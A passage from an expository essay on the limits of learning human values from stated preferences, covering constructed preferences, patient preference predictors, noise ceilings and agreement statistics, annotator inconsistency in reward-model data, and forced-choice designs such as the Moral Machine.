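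The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67 per cent of participants chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a more economical one. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. The researchers inferred from these answers which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4 per cent favoured the one that saved more lives. A preference model fitted to the choices would put far more weight on lives than one fitted to the filled-in numbers. Each model could accurately predict further answers to the kind of question it was fitted to.

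The experiments don't show that a model captures everything people value if it predicts their answers, even if asking the question creates the preference it measures. The money pump is a problem for the gambler only because she would rather have more chips than fewer, and Tversky and his colleagues relied on that same preference to diagnose the reversals. She had at least one stable preference before anyone asked, and a model that kept trading bets with her at her expense would misrepresent it.

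Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. In *The Construction of Preference*, which they later edited, Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise ask whether people must "sometimes" construct what they want. People construct preferences from values and beliefs they already have. A person may be quite sure that lives matter and that money could save lives elsewhere, yet have no settled rate of exchange between the two. A model that ignored lives would be wrong about her, but setting the rate at exactly two to one might imply a precision she never had. A range would represent her more accurately.

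People can construct their preferences well or badly. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that designers of environmental surveys should work as "architects" who help build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. If a person has taken the time to form a view and has reasons for it, a later model can misrepresent that view. But the finding that people construct preferences weakens the claim that their first answers to unfamiliar questions have any special authority.

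### The objection to treating preferences as values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. Preferentists believe that preferences adequately represent values, and that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. They train AI systems to satisfy the preferences of one or more people.

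Their central complaint is that a preference contains too little information, because it ranks one option above another without the reason for the ranking. Philosophers call values such as honesty, health or helpfulness thick concepts because they both describe a thing and evaluate it. People form preferences by applying such concepts, so a model without them may not extend the preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse. Suppose two dispatchers always send food to the neediest pantry, one because she thinks its clients have been treated unfairly and the other because she thinks the food does the most good there. Their answers are identical, but they may well disagree about what to do if a very needy pantry turns out to throw away a third of the food it receives.

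*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further, arguing that a preference captures the result of moral reasoning but leaves out the reasoning, so serious disagreements look like differences of taste. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current ways of training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as if they never changed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single score cannot always represent a person's values. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. A standard preference model is trained only on the final decision, whereas they propose also modelling the stages that lead to it. The person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then combines those evaluations as far as she can, and then decides.

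One response is to add the missing values as features, so that the score includes fairness or helpfulness as well as distance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this, but argue that such values are seldom simple measurements. Judging whether an action is helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Adding features works only where someone can say in advance what a value means in practice, as with "weeks since last donation".

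A defender can also point out that every alternative has drawbacks. A compact score is useful because it gives guidance about options no one has seen, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that any replacement should keep this property. Asking people for their reasons may not solve the problem, since they often can't explain their preferences and some invent explanations afterwards. Some decisions also force a trade-off, with or without a formula. If a van can go to only one pantry, somebody has to weigh need against distance.

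Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that learning a score from choices can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-offs that a score requires. That limit seems right. Their argument gives little reason to abandon a scoring rule for food donations, but it gives strong reason to distrust that kind of rule in a general adviser, which will keep meeting cases that people's answers never covered.

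### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

The choice of target matters most when the person can no longer object. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

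In many countries, relatives are supposed to apply substituted judgement, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should choose the same. Earp and colleagues report that, even under ideal research conditions, surrogates predict the patient's decision only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

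Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. A computer would then predict a patient's wishes from those of people like her. If most women of S's age and background would refuse tube feeding, it would predict that S would too.

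Critics objected that a prediction of a patient's choice could be accurate and still fail to respect her. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), Nathaniel Sharadin compared relying on such predictions to a problem in law. If one company runs 80 per cent of the buses in a town, that alone seems a poor reason to hold it liable for an accident caused by an unidentified bus, even though the bus was probably the company's. Sharadin concluded that anyone troubled by such evidence in court should also be concerned about it at the bedside. Stephen John argued that decisions for a patient should draw only on reasons and evidence that she herself took into account, or would have. This would usually rule out using her insurance status to predict whether she would refuse a feeding tube, since few people refuse one for that reason.

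Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a large language model trained further, with permission, on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or social media posts. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want feeding to continue.

Defenders of preference models reply to the complaint that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons by saying that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last month, doctors don't disregard him just because he never understood why. This is a good answer to the demand for understanding, but it doesn't justify relying on every accurate prediction. The husband doesn't need to understand his wife's reasons because she did the reasoning and told him the result. A prediction based on what people like her tend to choose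 gives no such access to her judgement.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, illustrates this point with an invented case in which a language model has learned from general text that people who order Chinese takeaway and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. A patient does both, so the model predicts that she would refuse, which happens to be what she would have wanted. This correct prediction is based on her own data but not on her values.

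Marchegiani builds a dilemma from this. If the patient's records contain evidence of her wishes, relatives and doctors should read it themselves, with the date and context that would show whether she was joking. If the records contain none, the predictor will guess from population patterns while sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that retrieves the patient's actual statements and sorts them into those for and against a treatment.

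The dilemma takes too little account of the cases in between. A patient may have left forty remarks about independence, religion and hospitals, none of which is decisive alone. Statistical models are good at combining weak evidence, and a distressed family may do it badly. But Marchegiani is right that the family needs to see what the prediction depends on. If a prediction relies on an email in which the patient said she would never want to live as her father did after his stroke, and her sister finds a later letter taking this back, everyone knows that the prediction has lost its support, whereas nobody could say what discovery should overturn the prediction about takeaway.

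The newest evidence on accuracy doesn't resolve what the model is supposed to represent. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a prototype by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others that reached up to 70.6 per cent accuracy, as good as or better than typical estimates for relatives. Starke and Jox had earlier been among the critics. In studies of this kind, researchers usually put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and compare the predictions with their answers.

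In the same paper, Earp and colleagues take up a question from another critic, Ben Schwan, who asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would make or the one most consistent with her values. They choose her values. They say doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine simply because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped her from consenting. But a model that predicted her refusal would be scored as correct against her answers, even though it would be wrong by their standard. If the model is supposed to represent values, 70.6 per cent agreement with stated choices is indirect evidence that it does, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such fears decide the answer.

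Whether a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons respects a patient depends partly on what respect for her autonomy requires. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, where a decision should fit the patient's preferences, from autonomy as sovereignty, where she should make it herself. A lucky prediction fits her preferences this time, but she still hasn't made the decision herself, and the same is true when a relative guesses for her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes the related point that even a prediction from rich personal data differs in kind from a preference that someone has formed, considered and authorised for later use.

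A patient can narrow that gap while she is still well. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using a predictor to draft her advance instructions, which she could correct and approve. A wrong reason in the draft would do less damage because she could strike it out. For S, who never had that chance, a prediction with reasons her family can check is better than a percentage alone, though either would be a substitute for a decision she didn't make.

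For each target, different evidence would count for or against a model:

| What the model should match | Evidence needed | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | Her answers to new questions like the decisions the model will face, with a clear statement of whose good she is to consider | It predicts the wrong option |
| What she would choose if informed and consistent | Her answers before and after she learns missing facts and sees her own contradictions, with the facts given in different orders | It keeps following answers that she has corrected |
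| What she endorses on reflection | Her principles, reasons and judgements about cases after she has compared them, and again some time later | It relies on considerations that she rejects |
| What is good for her | A defensible account of well-being, and evidence of how she fares under each option | It favours options that leave her worse off, even if she would choose them |

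## Reading the agreement score

An agreement score of 90 per cent can come from an excellent model or a rather poor one, even when the model only has to match someone's choices. How good the score is depends on how many questions the test contained, how hard they were, how consistently the person answers, and what a much simpler model would have scored.

### Sampling error

R2's learned model predicted 45 of his 50 answers. Another fifty questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A common method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson devised, keeps every rate p for which

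|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of questions. For 45 out of 50, the interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent.

| Correct predictions | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many questions, which few people will sit through.

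R2's own rule predicted 38 answers correctly, and its interval, 63 to 86 per cent, overlaps with the learned model's. The difference could still be more than luck, because both models faced the same questions and can be compared on those that only one got right. If the learned model alone was right on seven and the rule alone on none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If the numbers were twelve and five, it would occur about 14 per cent of the time. Both patterns give totals of 45 and 38, so the totals are not enough to judge the difference.

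### The noise ceiling

No model can perfectly predict a person who answers the same question differently on different days. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement that any model can be expected to reach with her. Suppose she gives her usual answer to each question 90 per cent of the time, and her answer on one occasion doesn't affect her answer on the next. The best strategy is to always predict her usual answer, so the noise ceiling is 90 per cent. A model may score higher on a short test by luck.

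Researchers can't observe her usual answers, but they can ask each question twice. She gives the same answer both times if both answers are usual or both are unusual, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Her repeat rate of 82 per cent is therefore lower than the 90 per cent ceiling. A model with 88 per cent agreement would predict her answers better than her own previous answers do, because her previous answers also contain noise.

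If r is the repeat rate, the same reasoning in reverse gives a ceiling of

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2,

but only if she is equally steady on every question. She might instead always give the same answer to 64 per cent of the questions and pick at random on the other 36 per cent. She would again repeat herself 82 per cent of the time (64 plus half of 36), yet the ceiling would now be 82 per cent as well. In general, the ceiling lies somewhere between r and the figure from the formula. Asking the questions more than twice helps to narrow the range. Memory can distort it, because someone who recognises a question and repeats the answer she remembers will look steadier than she is.

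A model whose agreement score is at the ceiling can still be wrong about how sure she is. If she picks one pantry over another 75 per cent of the time, a model that gives that choice a probability of 0.75 and one that gives it 0.99 make the same prediction, so they get the same agreement score. A measure that uses the probabilities, such as the log-likelihood from the fitting, would distinguish them.

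### Easy questions

Many random pairs barely test a model. When one pantry is nearer, poorer and has waited longer than the other, almost any sensible set of weights will rank it higher.

Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs are like this and the model gets 98 per cent of them right. If its overall agreement is 88 per cent, these easy pairs account for 78.4 of the 88 points. The other 9.6 come from the 20 hard pairs, where she had to weigh one consideration against another. The model is therefore right on 48 per cent of the hard pairs, which is no better than guessing.

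Such a result is less bad than it looks, because the best possible score is usually lower on hard pairs. If she gives her usual answer to them only 60 per cent of the time, a score of 48 per cent is 12 points below the best possible. Twenty pairs is also a very small sample. Ten right out of twenty has an uncertainty interval of 30 to 70 per cent, so a test of how a model handles trade-offs needs many more hard pairs, and random generation may not supply enough.

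The choice of which pairs count as hard should not depend on the model's mistakes. The gap between the model's scores is also a poor guide, because a model that gives too much weight to one feature, such as distance, will rate some pairs as easy that the person found difficult. It is safer to count how many features favour each option, or to use the person's response times, difficulty ratings or answers when asked the same question again.

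### Baselines

A baseline is a simpler prediction that the model should beat. A one-feature rule, such as "send the food to the nearest pantry", shows how much of the agreement a single consideration can account for. Comparing the model with another person's model shows how much of the agreement is specific to the person whose answers are being predicted.

Suppose the nearest-pantry rule agrees with 80 per cent of a volunteer's answers, another volunteer's model agrees with 85 per cent, and her own model agrees with 88 per cent. Most of her model's success then comes from what the two volunteers have in common. They may really share most of their values, so this isn't a fault in the model, but the test gives little evidence that the model has captured anything particular to her. Lee and colleagues made this check easy by giving everyone the same fifty test questions, so each participant's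 model can be run against everyone else's answers.

### How often people change their answers about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable people's answers are when more is at stake than a food delivery. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

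The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with an average of 45 hours between sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions at random to make the repeats harder to recognise.

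The design resembles that of earlier work by Boerstler and colleagues (2024), whose studies each had fewer than 50 participants. Participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. These changes were associated with difficult decisions and long response times.

In the larger study, people gave their less common answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent on two scenarios in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and clearly less consistent when equal numbers of features favoured each.

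These figures measure how often people give their usual answer, not how often they give the same answer twice. Someone who departs from her usual answer to a question 20 per cent of the time would give the same answer on two occasions only 68 per cent of the time. The measure also makes inconsistent people look more consistent than they are, because whichever answer they give more often counts as the usual one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin on six occasions would, on average, seem to give her "usual" answer 66 per cent of the time.

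People's answers were less stable when a model fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores, when their answers depended on more features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. The link with similar scores doesn't establish this, since ordinary Bradley–Terry noise also changes more answers when scores are close. The link with the number of features is more suggestive, though people who weigh many features may just make more mistakes.

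The researchers examined how instability affects prediction by fitting a neural-network version of Bradley–Terry to 80 per cent of each person's answers and testing it on the rest. They also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how much those models agreed. For the 153 people who were less stable than the median in both their repeated answers and their session models, the prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were more stable on both.

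The language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, showed a gap of only 5 points between these groups, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. This is some evidence that training a separate model for each person improves predictions, although GPT-2 also differs from the individual models in other ways.

Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, because inconsistent answers limit how accurately any model can predict them. Without knowing that limit for each group, we can't tell from the higher error rate whether the models fell further short of it for people who answered inconsistently.

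### Noise, learning or real ambivalence

A person who changes her answer may have revised her view, or may never have had a settled view on that question. Treating every changed answer as noise assumes that she had a fixed view all along. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that four of twenty people changed their opinions during interviews about the same kind of decision.

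The kidney experiment found some evidence that people's answers changed over time, as well as noise. In three of four tests on the group that was unstable on both measures, models fitted to one session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. Constant noise would have left the error rate flat. But a change in how people answer isn't necessarily a change in what they value. People whose repeated answers were stable relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, and that it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

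Ambivalence also comes in two kinds, which Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*: conflict, where strong considerations favour opposite answers, and indifference, where nothing much favours either. A person may be torn over whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers, but she is unlikely to care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If she has to choose, her answers to both questions may vary from day to day. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.50 will fit both sets of answers equally well, without representing that the first decision matters enormously to her.

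Asking a question twice in each of several sessions, as the kidney experiment did, helps to separate these explanations:

| Answers in three sessions | What they suggest | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, AA | A slip | Whether she stands by the odd answer |
| AA, BB, BB | A change of view | What changed, and which answer she now endorses |
| AB, BA, AB | No settled answer | Whether the options seem equal to her or she is torn, and how much the outcome matters |

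One question proves little, because someone answering at random would produce a clean switch like the one in the middle row about 6 per cent of the time, counting early and late switches in either direction. If several answers shift together, for instance all towards giving distance less weight, a change of view is a better explanation than chance. Her reasons are still needed to tell whether the shift came from reflection or fatigue.

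When a person answers the same question differently at different times, the reason for the change determines how the model should use her answers. If she has learned something, the model should follow her later answers, and poor agreement with her earlier ones is not a defect in the model. If she made slips, the model should average over her answers. If she is torn, neither answer should be treated as the correct one.

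### How consistent chatbot annotators are

Developers also judge reward models by their agreement with people's answers, which can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to queries from their own chat histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. When ten participants repeated their judgements after three days, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

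The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of preferences among people whose answers it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6 per cent for a chatbot with no training on such preferences. But the researchers tested the reward model only on the 291 "much better" judgements, out of 821 that passed their quality checks. The model might do considerably worse on the other two thirds, where the preferences were less clear.

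A repeat rate of 74 per cent would put the ceiling between 74 and 85 per cent, so the reward model could be almost at the ceiling or about 12 points below it. This range is rough because it depends on 46 comparisons by ten people, and a participant who called the responses equal the second time counted as having changed her answer.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people rated items instead of choosing between two. They counted an annotator as inconsistent when her scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20 per cent of such pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 36 per cent in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. The median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her similar pairs.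 The overall rate could be as low as 20 per cent only if annotators with many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

Some of the pairs were only similar, so the annotator could have had a reason to score them differently. For a stricter test, the researchers looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to identical responses to the same prompt. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot.

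Those proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, because the researchers selected cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends partly on the content of the prompt. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have an opinion about. That is reasonable, but it doesn't test what the annotator was thinking. A 15-point shift in a rating also needn't reverse a choice between two responses, so these percentages can't serve as a noise ceiling for pairwise comparisons.

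Inconsistency may not be harmless noise that averages out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, discarding inconsistent annotators to improve a model's agreement may also change whose judgements the model represents.

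Records of how people reach an answer could help identify indecision without asking every question again. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth at least twice between two responses disagreed with others more often, while rereading was more common among those who agreed. Someone can disagree with others and still answer consistently, so this finding is a reason to investigate the response pairs involved rather than discard them.

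### What to report with the score

A useful report would give the number of questions, the person's repeat rate, separate results for hard pairs and at least two baselines. It would also state which answers or people the researchers left out and why. For an imaginary volunteer, it might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement on new questions | 176 of 200, or 88% (95% interval 83% to 92%) |
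| Easy pairs | 157 of 160, or 98% (95% to 99%) |
| Hard pairs, chosen before fitting because features conflict | 19 of 40, or 48% (33% to 63%) |
| Same answer after two weeks | 33 of 40 repeated questions, or 83% |
| Estimated noise ceiling | Between 83% and 90%, before allowing for the small number of repeats |
| Nearest-pantry rule | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Another volunteer's model | 170 of 200, or 85% |
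| Exclusions | None; the 200 include questions she found difficult |

The 88 per cent is close to the ceiling, but another volunteer's model predicts her answers nearly as well, and there is no sign that her own model does better than chance on the hard pairs. She could reasonably let it handle the obvious deliveries and decide the difficult ones herself. To find out whether it could do more, the researchers would need to ask her about more hard pairs and repeat enough of them to learn whether she has settled answers for it to predict.

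## Checking whether the questions let people express what they value

Asking the imaginary volunteer more questions would help only if she could express what matters to her through her answers. A question may leave out a fact she cares about or an answer she would like to give. She may care about the combined result of all the decisions, when each question covers only one. Or she may be torn between two things she values, while a forced choice records only which one she picked. In each case, a model can predict her answers correctly without representing what she values.

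### A fact the question leaves out

Suppose a dispatcher cares above all about whether a pantry has a refrigerator, because food spoils without one.

If the questions mention refrigerators but the model doesn't record them, their influence will be attributed to something else. Suppose exactly one of the two pantries in each of 100 questions has a refrigerator, and in 85 of those questions it is the larger pantry. The dispatcher always picks the pantry with the refrigerator. A model that records only size can match 85 per cent of her choices by favouring larger pantries, but its weights will then wrongly suggest that she chooses by size on principle. The mistake becomes obvious if a donor gives refrigerators to the small pantries. A modeller could find it sooner by reading the 15 wrong predictions, since in all of them she chose a small pantry with a refrigerator.

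If the questions never say which pantries have refrigerators, the dispatcher has to answer from the other facts, and a weighted sum of those facts may predict every answer, leaving no errors to examine. She may also favour larger pantries because she guesses they have refrigerators, although she would ignore size if she knew which ones did. Held-out questions won't reveal the omission, because they leave out the same fact. Somebody has to ask her what else she would want to know before deciding.

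Designers sometimes leave a feature out on purpose, as Lee and colleagues did with recipients' addresses and types. That can keep participants from judging by race or gender. But without a record of who lives where, nobody can check whether the finished algorithm treats different groups alike. A charity can leave such facts out of the score and still use them to check the results.

### An answer the question doesn't offer

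The best-known dispute about forced choice concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to show millions of people unavoidable crashes and ask which outcome they preferred. They made about 40 million decisions in ten languages. The crashes varied along nine dimensions, including the number of people, their age, gender and social status, and whether the car swerved. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each dimension counted. Visitors could not answer that a dimension shouldn't count at all.

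In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much the available answers matter by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. They asked a separate question for each of eight dimensions, including gender. One randomly chosen group had to pick a side, for example killing men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally. On the gender question, 87.7 per cent of the first group chose to save the women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

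Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views. If so, at least 85 per cent of people would both save the women when forced to choose and ask for equal treatment when that was an option. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would score women about 2 points above men. It would predict new answers to the same question well, although only about 2 per cent of people wanted gender to make a difference.

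Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), accept that their users could not explicitly ask for equality, but they object to the wording of the new option. The other two answers mention killing and this one doesn't, though it could have described the car as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated the complaint and, in a second study, gave 843 Americans the option of a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Some of that fall may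 come from the second study's use of a different online panel, but the size of the majority for equality evidently depends on the phrasing. For gender, support fell by only about five points, so wording doesn't explain the majority for equality on that question.

Awad and colleagues also argue that users could express indifference indirectly. Every crash varied at least two dimensions, so someone who thought age was irrelevant could choose based on another. If enough people had done so, the estimated weight on age would have been close to zero. This is a good point about measuring weights. The original experiment found only a weak preference for saving women, which suggests that many people use gender only to break ties. A question about gender alone makes this weak preference look like a major principle. But giving gender a small weight is still different from ignoring it, because when everything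 else balances, a model with a small weight on gender will use it to choose who dies. Most people in Bigman and Gray's studies rejected that.

The reply adds evidence from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each dimension, already set to a rough estimate based on their choices. They could ask for equal treatment by moving a slider to the middle, without reading any loaded words. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives, younger people and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, consistent with the weak preferences in the original results.

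Social status was the exception, because people had favoured high-status characters in their choices but most often asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reveal an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the pooled answers might have revealed racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars.

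The two methods still give different results on age. About 80 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider settings clearly favoured the young. Neither result settles which view people hold. The slider users had volunteered to explain their decisions, and the sliders' starting positions may have kept their settings close to their earlier choices. On status, though, even the researchers who designed the forced choices agree that those choices misrepresented what people would explicitly ask for.

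In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people to choose between whole policies by saying which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9 per cent of the votes. This was also a forced choice, and a coarse one, because a person who wanted cars to save children but ignore wealth had to accept all the personal features or reject them all.

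### A value that concerns the whole pattern

The request to treat men and women equally concerns what the car does across many crashes, so it gives little guidance about a single crash in which either a man or a woman must die. Flanigan and Si developed a theory of such values. They define a decision rule as a specification of what to do in every case, and a priority as a ranking of whole decision rules from one point of view, such as how often each rule saves the larger group. A person can have several priorities, with different weights.

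A pairwise comparison is about one case. To work out what a priority implies for that case, Flanigan and Si hold the rule's decisions in all other cases fixed, change the decision in this one, and check whether the new rule ranks higher under that priority. If the priority is to save the larger group, doing so in one more crash improves the rule by the same amount whatever the car does in other crashes. They call such a priority perfectly separable. A priority is inseparable when the better decision in one case can depend on the decisions in the others.

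For example, a charity serves two neighbourhoods of equal size, East and West. On Monday and again on Tuesday it has food for only one of them, so the other goes without. A volunteer wants each neighbourhood to bear half of the missed deliveries. If s_E and s_W are the shares that East and West bear, she can score any plan by how far it departs from an even split:

u = −(s_E − ½)² − (s_W − ½)²

| Goes without on Monday | Goes without on Tuesday | East's share | West's share | u |
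|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | East | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| East | West | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| West | East | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| West | West | 0 | 1 | −½ |

Now someone asks her which neighbourhood should go without on Monday. Choosing West is better by ½ if East will miss Tuesday's delivery, and choosing East is better by ½ if West will miss it. The question doesn't mention Tuesday, so the two considerations cancel and she has no reason to prefer either answer. The same happens when someone asks her about Tuesday. Her answers make it seem that she doesn't care who goes without, although she cares a great deal about how the burden is shared.

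Suppose she also cares slightly about driving time, and skipping West saves more of it because West is farther away. She then has a reason to pick West in both questions. A model that contains only driving time can reproduce all her answers, and it will recommend that West go without on both days. Say that the even split carries 95 per cent of the weight and driving time 5 per cent, with each scored from 0 to 1. Alternating between the neighbourhoods scores 0.975 for her, the model's plan scores 0.05, and the worst possible plan scores 0.

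Asking her the same questions thousands of times would not help. Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when it favours each answer equally strongly under equally many versions of the rest of the rule, as it does here. They prove that removing such a priority leaves the pattern of answers unchanged, except perhaps for the overall amount of noise. Even someone who suspects that the priority exists cannot learn its weight from comparisons of single cases, because the answers fit any weight from zero to just below one.

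Proportionality, egalitarianism (the view that nobody should end up with too little) and equal treatment can all disappear in this way. Equal treatment requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in, say, a patient's ethnicity, so a single decision can neither satisfy nor violate it.

Flanigan and Si show that these priorities can vanish completely in small examples, but not that they always do. More often, an inseparable priority may affect the answers in a misleading way. If the volunteer thinks that West should bear 55 per cent of the missed deliveries, choosing West to miss Monday's delivery is better by 0.6 when East misses Tuesday's and worse by 0.4 when West does. Choosing West is better on average, so she picks West on both days. A standard model fitted to her answers then implies that West should miss every delivery, when she wanted something close to an even split.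 In more complicated cases, such priorities can even make someone prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a modeller may mistake for carelessness.

The standard models cannot represent these values because they score each option within its own case, so the highest total comes from choosing the highest-scoring option in every case, regardless of the other decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that random-utility models of this kind, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller, are exactly the special case of their theory in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never indecisive.

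Their result about lost priorities assumes that the volunteer gives equal consideration to everything the rule might do elsewhere, but a real volunteer might remember that West missed out last week. The food charity's questions stated how long each recipient had waited and how many donations it had recently received. A participant who wanted recipients to take turns could therefore favour the one that had waited longer, and a weighted sum can learn that preference. Including the history in the question lets people express a value of this kind, but only if the designers thought of it. Waiting times would not help someone who wanted the burden spread evenly across ethnic groups.

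Researchers could check this more directly by showing people whole plans. The volunteer would reveal her priority if asked whether West should miss both deliveries or each neighbourhood should miss one. For a real charity, they could apply two candidate rules to last year's donations and show her how many deliveries each neighbourhood would have missed.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and then asking for their reasons as they make comparisons. Each new priority would change how the researchers interpret the earlier answers. They have not tried this with participants, and turning words into formulas will be difficult. For instance, "save as many people as possible" could mean ranking rules by how often they save the larger group, or rejecting any rule that ever fails to save it. Researchers would still need to ask about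 whole rules to find priorities that can't be detected in single cases.

### A conflict the person cannot resolve

A person can see all the relevant facts and still be torn between the options. Bradley–Terry cannot distinguish this from indifference. Flanigan and Si do so by keeping separate tallies of the considerations for each option. In their model, a person is indifferent if the two tallies add up to less than some threshold. She is torn if the total is above that threshold but the difference between the tallies is small relative to the total.

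With a threshold of 0.25 for the total, and a difference of less than a quarter of the total counting as small, three questions might look like this:

| Considerations for A | Considerations for B | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Prefers A |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Torn |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifferent |

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it gives A the same probability in the last two rows.

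In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They let 62 participants answer that a coin flip should decide and made another 60 pick a patient. They conclude that indecision is not the same as choosing at random, and they show why this matters with an imaginary vote. X beats Y by ten votes to six when voters must choose, but when the same voters can say they are undecided, Y leads by five votes to four, with seven undecided.

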